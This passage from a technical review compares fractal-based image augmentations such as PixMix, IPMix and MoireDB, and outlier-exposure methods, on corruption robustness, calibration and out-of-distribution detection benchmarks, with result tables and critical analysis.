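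IPMix processes three copies of the image separately. Each copy goes through up to three operations, which are either ordinary changes, such as to brightness, or blends with a fractal or an altered copy of the image. IPMix then averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the clean image. To blend two pictures, it can add them, multiply them, or choose at random which one to use, either for each pixel or for each color value of each pixel. The label stays the same.

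Some of PixMix's fractals come from an escape-time algorithm, which assigns each pixel a complex number $c$ and repeatedly replaces $z$ with $z^2 + c$, starting from zero. When $c = 1$, $z$ keeps growing (1, 2, 5, 26, ...), while when $c = -1$, it alternates between −1 and 0. Coloring each pixel by how its sequence behaves produces a detailed fractal.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several networks. The CIFAR figures in the table are averages over four network designs, and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50. The ImageNet corruption error is relative to that of AlexNet, an older network.

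| Measure | Ordinary | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error, CIFAR-100 | 21.1% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Mean corruption error, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Mean corruption error, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Mean corruption error, ImageNet | 78.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| AUPR on outliers from ImageNet-O | 16.2% | 17.3% | 18.2% |

IPMix does better than PixMix on every row, but only the last row concerns outlier detection. ImageNet-O is a difficult set of pictures from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and both methods improve detection on it only slightly. Removing the patches from IPMix lowered its AUPR from 18.2% to 17.7%, so the patches account for about half of its lead over PixMix. The networks in the table are all convolutional. On a small vision transformer, PixMix raised the classification error on CIFAR-100 from 40.1% to 48.7%, while IPMix lowered it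 to 32.6%.

The IPMix results also fit the complexity hypothesis less well. With IPMix, the choice of mixing set hardly affected robustness on CIFAR-100. The mean corruption error was 28.6% with its own fractals, 29.0% with FractalDB and 29.1% with Dead Leaves. With PixMix, Dead Leaves had been 5.7 points worse than the standard mixing set. IPMix's way of mixing may therefore make up for simpler pictures. Huang and colleagues did not report outlier detection for this comparison, although that is where the mixing sets differed most with PixMix.

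### MoireDB: interference patterns from a formula

Artists made the fractals from DeviantArt, and some are protected by copyright, so commercial use of PixMix's mixing set is legally uncertain. *MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set with moiré patterns, the fringes that appear when regular patterns overlap. A short formula can generate any number of them without a trained network.

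Each picture combines up to three patterns of concentric rings with random centers. A pattern's brightness at distance $r$ from its center follows $\cos(\nu \pi r)$, where a random $\nu$ between 0.01 and 0.05 sets the rings 40 to 200 pixels apart. Suppose two patterns both have $\nu = 0.02$. A point 100 pixels from both centers lies on a bright ring in each, so it is bright. A point 100 pixels from one center and 50 from the other lies on a bright ring and a dark one, so it is gray. The fringes form where such points alternate.

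Matsuo and colleagues generated 14,230 patterns, the same number as the original fractals, and used them in the PixMix algorithm. The table gives error rates. Adversarial images contain tiny changes chosen by an attacker to cause mistakes.

| Mixing set | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Adversarial CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 26.4% | 50.0% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
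| FractalDB | 11.9% | 35.0% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| Fractal art | 10.8% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 93.2% |
| Feature visualizations | 9.5% | 30.3% | 78.6% | 92.3% |
| Moiré patterns | 9.4% | 30.9% | 84.2% | 95.4% |

The moiré patterns did better than fractal art on corrupted images but worse on adversarial ones. Matsuo and colleagues write that their patterns gave the best robustness on both datasets, but feature visualizations did better on corrupted CIFAR-100 and on all the adversarial images. They tested fractals and visualizations only separately, while standard PixMix combines them. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues had reported corruption errors of 9.5% and 30.5% for the combined set, which the moiré patterns roughly match.

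None of these tests included outliers. In the original tests, FractalDB was only 1.6 points worse than the curated fractals on corrupted CIFAR-100 but 6.4 points worse at detection, so good robustness doesn't guarantee good detection. Moiré patterns could have the same weakness.

### Newer ways to add fractals

Several later methods also use fractals but change what they are combined with or where they are added. *LayerMix* (Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi, 2025) uses them with the same aim of making networks robust to distribution shifts. *DiffuseMix* (2024) first blends an image with a version from a diffusion model and then adds a fractal. In its tests, adding fractals to ordinary training raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars but lowered it by 0.4 points on flowers. Adding them to other augmentation methods reduced accuracy on all four datasets, whereas combining PixMix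 with CutMix did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100.

*InstructMixup* (2026) criticizes PixMix, IPMix and DiffuseMix for adding fractals regardless of what the image shows. Islam and colleagues' $S^2$-FracMix responds to the same concern by choosing patches that stand out from their surroundings. It blends each patch with a fractal at 20% weight, rotates or blurs parts of it, enlarges it to the size of the image and blends it back in.

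On a dataset of car models, this method was 92.8% accurate, compared with 92.3% when it added fractals to the whole image and 85.5% for ordinary training, so placing the fractals selectively added only about half a percentage point. The main comparisons by Islam and colleagues cover nine other augmentation methods but not PixMix, and the test on car models measures only accuracy. Selective placement could weaken detection if PixMix works by teaching a network to ignore unfamiliar patterns, because the network would see fewer of them in the background.

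## What PixMix changes in robustness, calibration and detection

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues presented a short version of PixMix at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop and the full paper at CVPR 2022, a computer vision conference. Besides clean accuracy, they measured corruption error, calibration, outlier detection, consistency and resistance to adversarial attack.

The consistency test uses sequences in which an image gradually moves, brightens or zooms. The flip rate is the probability that the network assigns different classes to two neighboring frames, so lower is better. In the adversarial test, a program searches in 20 steps for changes to an image that cause the network to make a mistake. It can change each color value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

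### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The first table gives results for a Wide Residual Network trained on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for every measure except AUROC. The calibration error is the RMS error on corrupted images.

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Flip rate | Adversarial error | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
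| Ordinary | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 19.9 | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| AutoAugment | 19.6 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 80.4 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.9 | 50.3 | 11.3 | 97.0 | 13.8 | 90.3 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

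These figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text differs slightly for Outlier Exposure (OE), with a corruption error of 51.5% and a calibration error of 15.2%. In both tables, OE barely changes corruption error, as one would expect from a loss that acts only on outliers.

On CIFAR-10, PixMix lowered the corruption error from 26.4% to 9.5% and the calibration error from 22.7% to 3.7%. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 91.9% to 97.0%, compared with 98.4% for Outlier Exposure.

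The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50. Corruption error is again relative to AlexNet's, which counts as 100, so a value of 78 means 78% of AlexNet's error, not that the network misclassifies 78% of the images. Renditions are drawings, cartoons, origami and similar depictions of ImageNet classes. The SIN method trains on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

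| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Error on renditions | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 11.1 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 62.3 | 7.3 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 66.5 | 9.1 | 78.4 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 8.0 | 84.4 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 61.7 | 9.2 | 84.2 |
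| SIN | 25.4 | 70.9 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 84.8 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 60.1 | 6.3 | 85.7 |

PixMix leads clearly on corruption error, but its lead in detection over SIN, AutoAugment and AugMix is 1.5 points or less. Every method except SIN ended with a clean error between 22.4% and 22.9%, so the gain in clean accuracy is not specific to fractals. The researchers fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and don't specify whether the ordinary network received the same extra training. If it didn't, longer training could account for some of the improvement.

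PixMix is the only method in the comparison that improved every measure over ordinary training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, usually by more than the others did. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues write that it is the first augmentation to achieve a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that it improves some measures without worsening any. Their tables don't support this for every dataset, because AutoAugment and AugMix also beat ordinary training on all 12 measures reported for ImageNet, and AugMix did so on all 11 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, AugMix lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 89.2%, and AutoAugment made the network less consistent.

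PixMix improves accuracy under attack, but too little to be useful or to make a network adversarially robust. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 82.1% of adversarial images, down from 91.3%, and the CIFAR-100 network still misclassifies 92.9%. On ImageNet, the same attack reduces the accuracy of every network to zero.

### Two ways to lower calibration error

PixMix, OE and Mixup all greatly reduced calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but probably in different ways. An overconfident network can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence or by answering correctly more often. For example, if confidence stays at 80% while accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 10.

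A network's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, assuming it is overconfident by a similar amount on all images. For corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this gives 81% for ordinary training, 78% for PixMix and 64% for OE. PixMix therefore seems to have closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy from 50.0% to 69.5%. OE left accuracy almost unchanged, so its improvement in calibration must come from lower confidence.

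On clean CIFAR-100 images, PixMix reduced calibration error from 14.6% to 7.0%. Accuracy rose by only one point, so most of that improvement must come from lower confidence. PixMix also makes a network more accurate on corrupted images.

Better calibration does not imply better detection. Mixup lowered the calibration error from 31.2% to 13.0%, but it also lowered AUROC from 77.7% to 71.7%. Nor did Mixup improve calibration under every kind of shift. On ImageNet renditions, Mixup raised the calibration error from 19.7% to 44.6% and CutMix raised it to 43.5%, while PixMix lowered it to 11.0%. PixMix's calibration error on ImageNet also grew much more slowly than with ordinary training as corruptions became more severe.

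All these calibration figures are for ID images, so they are not comparable with those in the 2018 OE paper.

### How close PixMix comes to Outlier Exposure

On CIFAR-100, PixMix's average AUROC across seven outlier sets is one point below OE's, although PixMix uses no examples labelled as outliers. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues conclude that it nearly matches OE. Three of the seven sets contain artificial images. The paper reports results for each set only for a ResNet-18 trained on the scene photographs of Places365 and then fine-tuned for 10 epochs with PixMix or OE.

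| Outliers | Ordinary | OE | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise (each value −1 or 1) | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Places69 (other types of scene) | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |

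PixMix detects the noise and the blobs perfectly. On the four sets of photographs, the average AUROC is 71.9% for ordinary training, 78.4% for PixMix and 85.3% for OE, so PixMix achieves about half of OE's gain. OE's largest lead over PixMix is 15 points, on ImageNet images. Neither method helps much with new types of scene, which are the outliers most like the training data.

AUPR shows the same pattern. PixMix averages 76.2% over all seven sets, compared with 66.9% for OE, but on the four sets of photographs alone it averages 58.4%, compared with 67.6% for OE. PixMix's overall lead comes from the two kinds of noise, on which OE scores only 54.1% and 44.9%.

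A simple average gives three artificial sets nearly as much weight as four sets of photographs, but a system that needs to recognize unfamiliar objects gains little from perfect scores on noise. Detecting noise is still of some use in a deployed system, since a failing camera can produce it.

OE may have had an advantage on the ImageNet test images. Its Places69 result matches the one in the 2018 paper, which took its training outliers for Places365 from ImageNet-22K. If Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues reused that network or its training method, OE had trained on pictures from the same larger collection as the ImageNet test images, though from different classes. PixMix had no such examples. In that case, the comparison shows how suitable outliers can help, but it may overstate the lead OE would have on photographs from an unrelated source.

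The near-tie on CIFAR-100 may depend on artificial images too. If PixMix also scored 100% on the three artificial sets there, its average on the other four, which contain textures, house numbers and scenes, would be about 81%. The averages over all seven sets leave out CIFAR-10, whose images are among the hardest outliers for a CIFAR-100 network.

### Which corruptions PixMix helps with

Averaging across corruptions can also mislead. The table groups the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C and gives the mean published error for each group, again relative to AlexNet.

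| Group | Ordinary | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 79.3 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
| Blur (4 types) | 82.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Weather and brightness (4 types) | 72.3 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Digital (contrast, stretching, pixelation, JPEG) | 79.3 | 72.3 | 69.3 |

PixMix lowers the error from 78 to 53 for Gaussian noise and from 75 to 53 for reduced contrast, but only from 90 to 88 for glass blur and from 88 to 85 for elastic stretching. The three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 44% of PixMix's total improvement. PixMix leads AugMix by 5.2 points across the whole benchmark but by only 2.1 on the 12 types other than noise, and AugMix does better on blur.

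PixMix contains no operation that adds noise, so its gain on noise must come indirectly from the pictures or the way it blends them. Fractals have fine detail with sharp changes between neighboring pixels, which may make the network rely less on such detail when it classifies an image. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues compared augmentations that use noise separately, because they thought these methods might have an unfair advantage when the added noise almost matches the test corruptions. One of them, EDSR, alters images with an image-processing network whose weights contain noise. Its corruption error was 65.4, slightly below PixMix's 65.8, but it lowered AUROC from 79.7% to 71.7%.

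The same paper also reports errors on ImageNet-C-bar, a second set of 10 corruptions. These are ordinary error rates, not relative to AlexNet.

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 83 | 48 |
| Single-frequency waves | 80 | 76 | 47 |
| Plasma (cloud-like patterns) | 77 | 71 | 48 |
| Blue sample noise | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 75 | 65 |
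| Brown noise | 45 | 42 | 34 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 48 | 48 |
| Sparkles | 38 | 36 | 33 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Refraction | 48 | 45 | 44 |
| Average | 61.0 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

PixMix matches or beats AugMix on every type. But 60% of its improvement over ordinary training comes from the two kinds of waves and the plasma patterns. Without those three, its lead over AugMix falls from about 12 points to 5.

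### Similarity between training pictures and test corruptions

The large gains on waves could mean that PixMix teaches a network to ignore unfamiliar patterns in general, or that its mixing set contains pictures that look like the test corruptions. The feature visualizations in that set tend to show stripes, grids and curves, and programs usually generate plasma patterns with a fractal algorithm.

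Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied how much the similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions matters. They first tested networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by motion blur. None of the training augmentations contained blur, but networks trained with shifts and other geometric changes still did much better than ordinary ones, while networks trained with color changes did not. The augmentation overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur. Excluding a test corruption from training by name therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test.

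To measure similarity, they pass images through an ordinary trained network and record the features $\hat{f}(x)$ from its last hidden layer. They represent an image change $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by the average shift it causes in those features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

The minimal sample distance compares the average corruption $c$ with the closest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

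$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \bigr\rVert$$

For example, suppose there are two features and the corruption shifts them by (4, 0) on average. Three sampled augmentations shift them by (0, 3), (3, 0) and (−5, 0), at distances of 5, 1 and 9 from the corruption. The minimal distance is 1, although the average of the three shifts is 4.8 away from the corruption.

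The minimum is useful because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training mixture was impulse noise. They then built 512 augmentation schemes from nine standard operations, trained a network on each scheme, and compared its error with the distance. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

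This matters for PixMix because its mixing set contains 18,930 pictures. By this account, a small fraction of them could be enough to prepare a network for a corruption they resemble. The account also fits the results on blur, where AugMix, which averages altered copies of an image, did better than PixMix.

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check whether robustness to the corruptions in ImageNet-C extends to dissimilar ones. They created 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 farthest from ImageNet-C in feature space, and adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network did about equally well on both sets. Every augmentation they tested did worse on the new set. Error rose from 49.2% on ImageNet-C to 52.4% on the new set with AugMix, and from 49.3% to 56.6% with Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise.

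Mintun and colleagues did not test PixMix, which came later. Its ImageNet results show the opposite pattern: it reduces error by 16% on ImageNet-C and by 27% on ImageNet-C-bar, though the comparison is approximate because the two errors use different scales. The evidence that PixMix's robustness is general is weaker than it first appears, because the new corruptions were chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C and may still resemble the fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix mixes in. The moiré patterns that Matsuo and colleagues later used as a mixing set would overlap with the test even more, since they consist of concentric waves.

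The CIFAR-10 version of the new set partly tests this explanation, because it contains neither plasma patterns nor the two kinds of waves. On CIFAR-10, PixMix reduced the error from 26.4% to 9.5% on the original corruptions and from 26.4% to 13.6% on the new ones. Its advantage shrinks on dissimilar corruptions, as the older augmentations' advantage did. The CIFAR and ImageNet experiments differ in image size and network, so the reversal between them doesn't prove that overlap is the cause. Measuring the minimal sample distance between PixMix images and each corruption would test the explanation directly.

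Even so, similarity can't explain all of PixMix's benefit. Its 48% reduction on CIFAR-10 is still large, compared with 38% for AugMix on the same images. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues also base their case for generality on very different kinds of tests. PixMix lowered the error on ImageNet renditions by 3.7 points, although origami and cartoons do not look like photographs blended with fractals. They also report that, when noise is excluded, PixMix's predictions on gradually changing ImageNet images were more stable than those of noise-based augmentations.

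PixMix may work partly because its mixing set is varied. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations with a wide range of effects generalized better, which they attribute to a higher chance of resembling a new corruption. They also found that adding many augmentations unlike the corruption did little harm as long as a similar one was present. A large, varied mixing set could therefore provide robustness to many corruptions, but that robustness may not extend to corruptions unlike anything in the set, such as glass blur.

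### Independent tests of detection

The ImageNet tests in OpenOOD v1.5 contain no artificial noise or blobs, so they better show whether PixMix helps with unfamiliar objects. Zhang and colleagues compared six augmentations on these tests, using a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Besides the MSP, they used two methods that change the network's internal activations at test time. ReAct clips unusually large activations, and ASH removes some and rescales the rest. The table gives AUROC.

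| ID dataset and score | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, AugMix | Near-OOD, PixMix | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, AugMix | Far-OOD, PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, MSP | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet-200, ASH | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.4 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, MSP | 76.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet-1K, ReAct | 77.4 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 91.6 |
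| ImageNet-1K, ASH | 78.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 92.2 |

PixMix improved six of the ten results and worsened four. With the MSP on ImageNet-1K, it improved detection by 0.8 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.4 on far-OOD inputs, far less than the 6-point gain on ImageNet in the original paper. The difference is consistent with the Places365 breakdown, where most of the gain came from artificial images. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD detection fell by about one point with either score. This drop is probably not due to chance, because the standard deviation over three training runs of the ordinary networks was at most 0.2 points on these tests. PixMix also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 85.8%, but raised it on ImageNet-1K from 76.2% to 77.4%.

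AugMix matched or beat ordinary training on all ten tests. Its near-OOD result with ASH on ImageNet-1K was the best in the benchmark at the time. In the original PixMix paper, AugMix did worse than PixMix at detection on every dataset. Differences in training may partly explain the reversal. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left out AugMix's loss for encouraging consistent predictions, which needs at least three times as much memory per batch. Zhang and colleagues used official networks where possible, and these may have been trained with that loss.

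Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentations help detection, especially with a strong score. They suggest that varied training images lead a network to rely more on features related to the classes' meaning and less on accidental ones, such as fine textures. An outlier that shares only the accidental features would activate the network less. This explanation is plausible for AugMix, but their results only partly support their conclusion. On ImageNet-200, four of the six augmentations did worse than ordinary training on near-OOD inputs with the MSP. The explanation also doesn't account for why PixMix lost 3.6 points on far-OOD inputs with ASH.

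That loss may occur because ASH and ReAct depend on the activations that ordinary training produces. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone. Many detectors, including ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the ordinary network, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. PixMix may change the activations enough that the usual rules for clipping and rescaling no longer suit them.

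The 2026 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues includes two PixMix networks, with average AUROCs of 88.1% after 90 epochs of training and 87.3% after 180. AugMix scored 89.7%, RegMixup 88.1%, Mixup 84.1% and CutMix 79.7%. PixMix avoids the losses that come with Mixup and CutMix, but it does not stand out among the other augmentations. The test outliers included handwritten digits and synthetic images as well as photographs, so PixMix's strength on artificial pictures could have raised its average.

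The evidence that PixMix improves calibration is stronger. Krumpl and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 1.5% on clean ImageNet images for the PixMix network trained for 90 epochs, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training, 1.9% for AugMix and about 20% for Mixup.

Islam and colleagues report that their 2026 method, $S^2$-FracMix, does better than PixMix on all five original measures besides clean accuracy. Its adversarial error is 89.2%, against 92.9% for PixMix. Their comparison of clean error seems to mix two datasets. They give $S^2$-FracMix an error of 19.8% and PixMix 22.6%, but 22.6% is PixMix's published error on ImageNet, while its adversarial error is for CIFAR-100. PixMix's clean error on CIFAR-100 was 20.3%. If 19.8% is also a CIFAR-100 figure, the advantage is 0.5 points instead of 2.8.

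On the car models, they report 92.8% accuracy for their method and 86.7% for PixMix. They attribute the difference to their method adding fractals only to the parts of an image that stand out. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as how they alter and blend the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the fractals are placed.

The detection results for PixMix in the original paper, OpenOOD v1.5 and the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues all come from convolutional networks, so these results may not hold for vision transformers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, PixMix made a small transformer much less accurate on CIFAR-100.

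## Detection gains and accuracy costs on standardized benchmarks

Many early papers on OOD detection reported scores that were too favorable because of how the researchers ran their tests. One cause was how they chose settings, such as a temperature, which most detectors have. Zhang and colleagues list several well-known methods whose developers used the test outliers to choose these settings or to train the model.

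Suppose a method has 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 85%, and the measured values scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the 20 measured values will average about 87%, even though the settings are equally good. If the settings do differ, the chosen one may also work well only on the outliers used to choose it.

Training outliers that shared categories with the test outliers also raised scores, a flaw that OpenOOD v1.5 corrected.

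Some test sets were misleading. Resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN contain obvious resizing artifacts, so a detector can recognize them without identifying any unfamiliar object. ImageNet-O has a different bias because its creators picked images that fooled a ResNet-50 scored by MSP. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out all of these test sets. It also averages three training runs on every dataset except ImageNet-1K, whereas the first version used one.

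### What OpenOOD v1.5 found about training methods

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found none that did best on every dataset. For example, ASH, which changes a network's activations at test time, had the highest AUROCs in their main ImageNet-1K comparison, at 78.2% on near-OOD inputs and 95.7% on far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the MSP.

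Training methods that use no collected outliers did well on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm reached 92.3% on near-OOD inputs and 96.7% on far-OOD inputs, while the best post-hoc scores reached 90.6% and 93.5%. RotPred, which adds the training task of predicting how an image is rotated, reached 92.7% on near-OOD inputs. But on CIFAR-100 near-OOD inputs, RotPred reached only 76.4%, compared with 80.3% for MSP.

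These methods lost their advantage on larger images. On ImageNet-200, all nine that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than the MSP on near-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-1K, none of the seven they tested matched ASH applied to an ordinary network. They suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training. For methods without an official ImageNet-1K network, they fine-tuned an already trained classifier for 30 epochs, which may have disadvantaged methods designed for training from scratch.

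Training on auxiliary outliers did not always improve detection either. Besides OE and MixOE, the benchmark includes two methods that use them. MCD gives the network several output layers and trains them to disagree on outliers, and UDG uses clustering to find outliers in a mixed pool. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD inputs, MCD scored 77.1% and UDG 78.0%, both lower than MSP with ordinary training, while OE scored 88.3%. UDG also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

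### Newer outlier methods under the same protocol

In 2026, Wan and colleagues used the OpenOOD protocol to compare OE with several later methods. MixOE blends outliers with familiar images, DOE and DAL search for harder outliers, and AOE replaces OE's uniform target with a softened prediction. LogitNorm uses no outliers, and the MSP row gives the results for ordinary training.

All networks are ResNet-18s. "Near" and "far" are AUROCs in percent, and "accuracy" is clean accuracy. The AOE row is for the version that learns its temperature and the network's weights together.

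| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 95.06 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 77.25 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 86.37 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 94.30 | 78.47 | 81.53 | 76.34 | 82.21 | 93.31 | 86.18 |
| OE | 94.82 | 96.00 | 94.63 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 76.84 | 84.51 | 88.21 | 85.78 |
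| MixOE | 88.73 | 91.93 | 94.55 | 80.95 | 76.40 | 75.13 | 82.57 | 88.39 | 85.73 |
| DOE | 94.84 | 94.67 | 94.32 | 86.61 | 84.30 | 75.69 | 83.23 | 88.24 | 79.87 |
| DAL | 94.42 | 91.92 | 92.95 | 85.97 | 82.42 | 75.60 | 85.17 | 88.55 | 86.18 |
| AOE | 95.64 | 97.04 | 94.79 | 88.32 | 86.04 | 76.90 | 85.57 | 89.24 | 86.49 |

On the CIFAR datasets, OE raises AUROC by 3.7 to 8.0 points. On ImageNet-200, it gains only 1.2 points on near-OOD inputs and loses 1.9 on far-OOD inputs. Every outlier method in the table does worse than the MSP on ImageNet-200 far-OOD inputs, while LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, does 3.2 points better than the MSP.

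Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern for OE, with a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 1.1. But the loss largely disappears when measured by FPR95. On ImageNet-200 far-OOD inputs, FPR95 is 35.43% for the MSP, 35.18% for OE and 33.08% for AOE. OE would therefore not harm detection at that one threshold, although it ranks the inputs less well overall.

The figures Wan and colleagues report for OE and MixOE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimals, including the standard deviations, so Wan and colleagues probably copied them. If so, AOE's lead on those datasets could partly reflect differences in how the two teams ran their experiments.

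The improvements over OE in the paper's abstract also combine results from two versions of AOE, using the better result on each test. For example, the 9.11-point reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 far-OOD inputs comes from the version that alternates between updating the temperature and the weights. The version in the table above reduced it by 8.70 points.

The paper also gives two values for MixOE's FPR95 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD inputs, 86.79% and 57.95%. The second must be correct, because it is the average of the rates on the two near-OOD test sets, 67.94% and 47.95%. Averaging it with the far-OOD figure of 40.12% also gives the paper's overall average of 49.03%.

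### Where the gains come from

Zhang and colleagues say OE has a high near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 because its auxiliary outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet. Readers can check this explanation against the results for individual test sets.

Wan and colleagues give such results for VOS, which generates artificial outliers in feature space and needs no collected ones, but not for ordinary training. VOS can stand in for ordinary training here because its near-OOD and far-OOD averages on the CIFAR datasets are within 0.7 points of the MSP's, except on CIFAR-100 far-OOD inputs, where its average is 3.6 points higher. The table gives AUROC.

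| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, VOS | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, VOS | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 86.57 | 90.54 | 79.14 | 76.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.84 | 99.11 | 82.73 | 99.89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 91.56 | 90.22 | 82.29 | 80.68 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.18 | 99.60 | 84.23 | 84.37 |
| Textures | 89.68 | 97.58 | 78.41 | 82.18 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 89.90 | 96.58 | 80.34 | 78.39 |

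For CIFAR-100, OE beats VOS by 17 points on Tiny ImageNet but is 0.4 points worse on average across the other five sets. Its near-OOD advantage comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the network can lower the outlier loss during training by learning how shrunken ImageNet pictures differ from CIFAR pictures. This doesn't help the network detect CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the training data, and OE does worse than VOS on them.

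The CIFAR-10 network seems to have learned more than how to recognize the source of the images. Its largest gain, 10 points, is also on Tiny ImageNet, but it gains 4 points on CIFAR-100 and about 7 or 8 on house numbers, textures and scenes. Detection gets worse only on MNIST, and only slightly.

On ImageNet-200, the known classes and the auxiliary outliers both come from ImageNet-1K, so the network can't use an image's source to tell them apart during training. This could be why OE gains so little there. Compared with VOS, OE is 2.5 points better on SSB-hard, whose images also come from the wider ImageNet collection, and 1.5 points better on NINCO. It is 1.1 points worse on OpenImage-O and over 3 points worse on both iNaturalist and Textures. OE again compares better on test outliers from the same source as the training outliers, but the effect is much weaker than on CIFAR-100.

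Searching for harder outliers improves detection on some test sets but worsens it on others. On CIFAR-100, DAL raises AUROC on house numbers from OE's 84.4% to 97.1% but lowers it on MNIST digits from 80.7% to 67.9%. DOE shows a similar trade-off, with 95.7% on house numbers and 72.5% on digits. Both methods have higher far-OOD averages than OE despite their large losses on digits.

### The cost in accuracy

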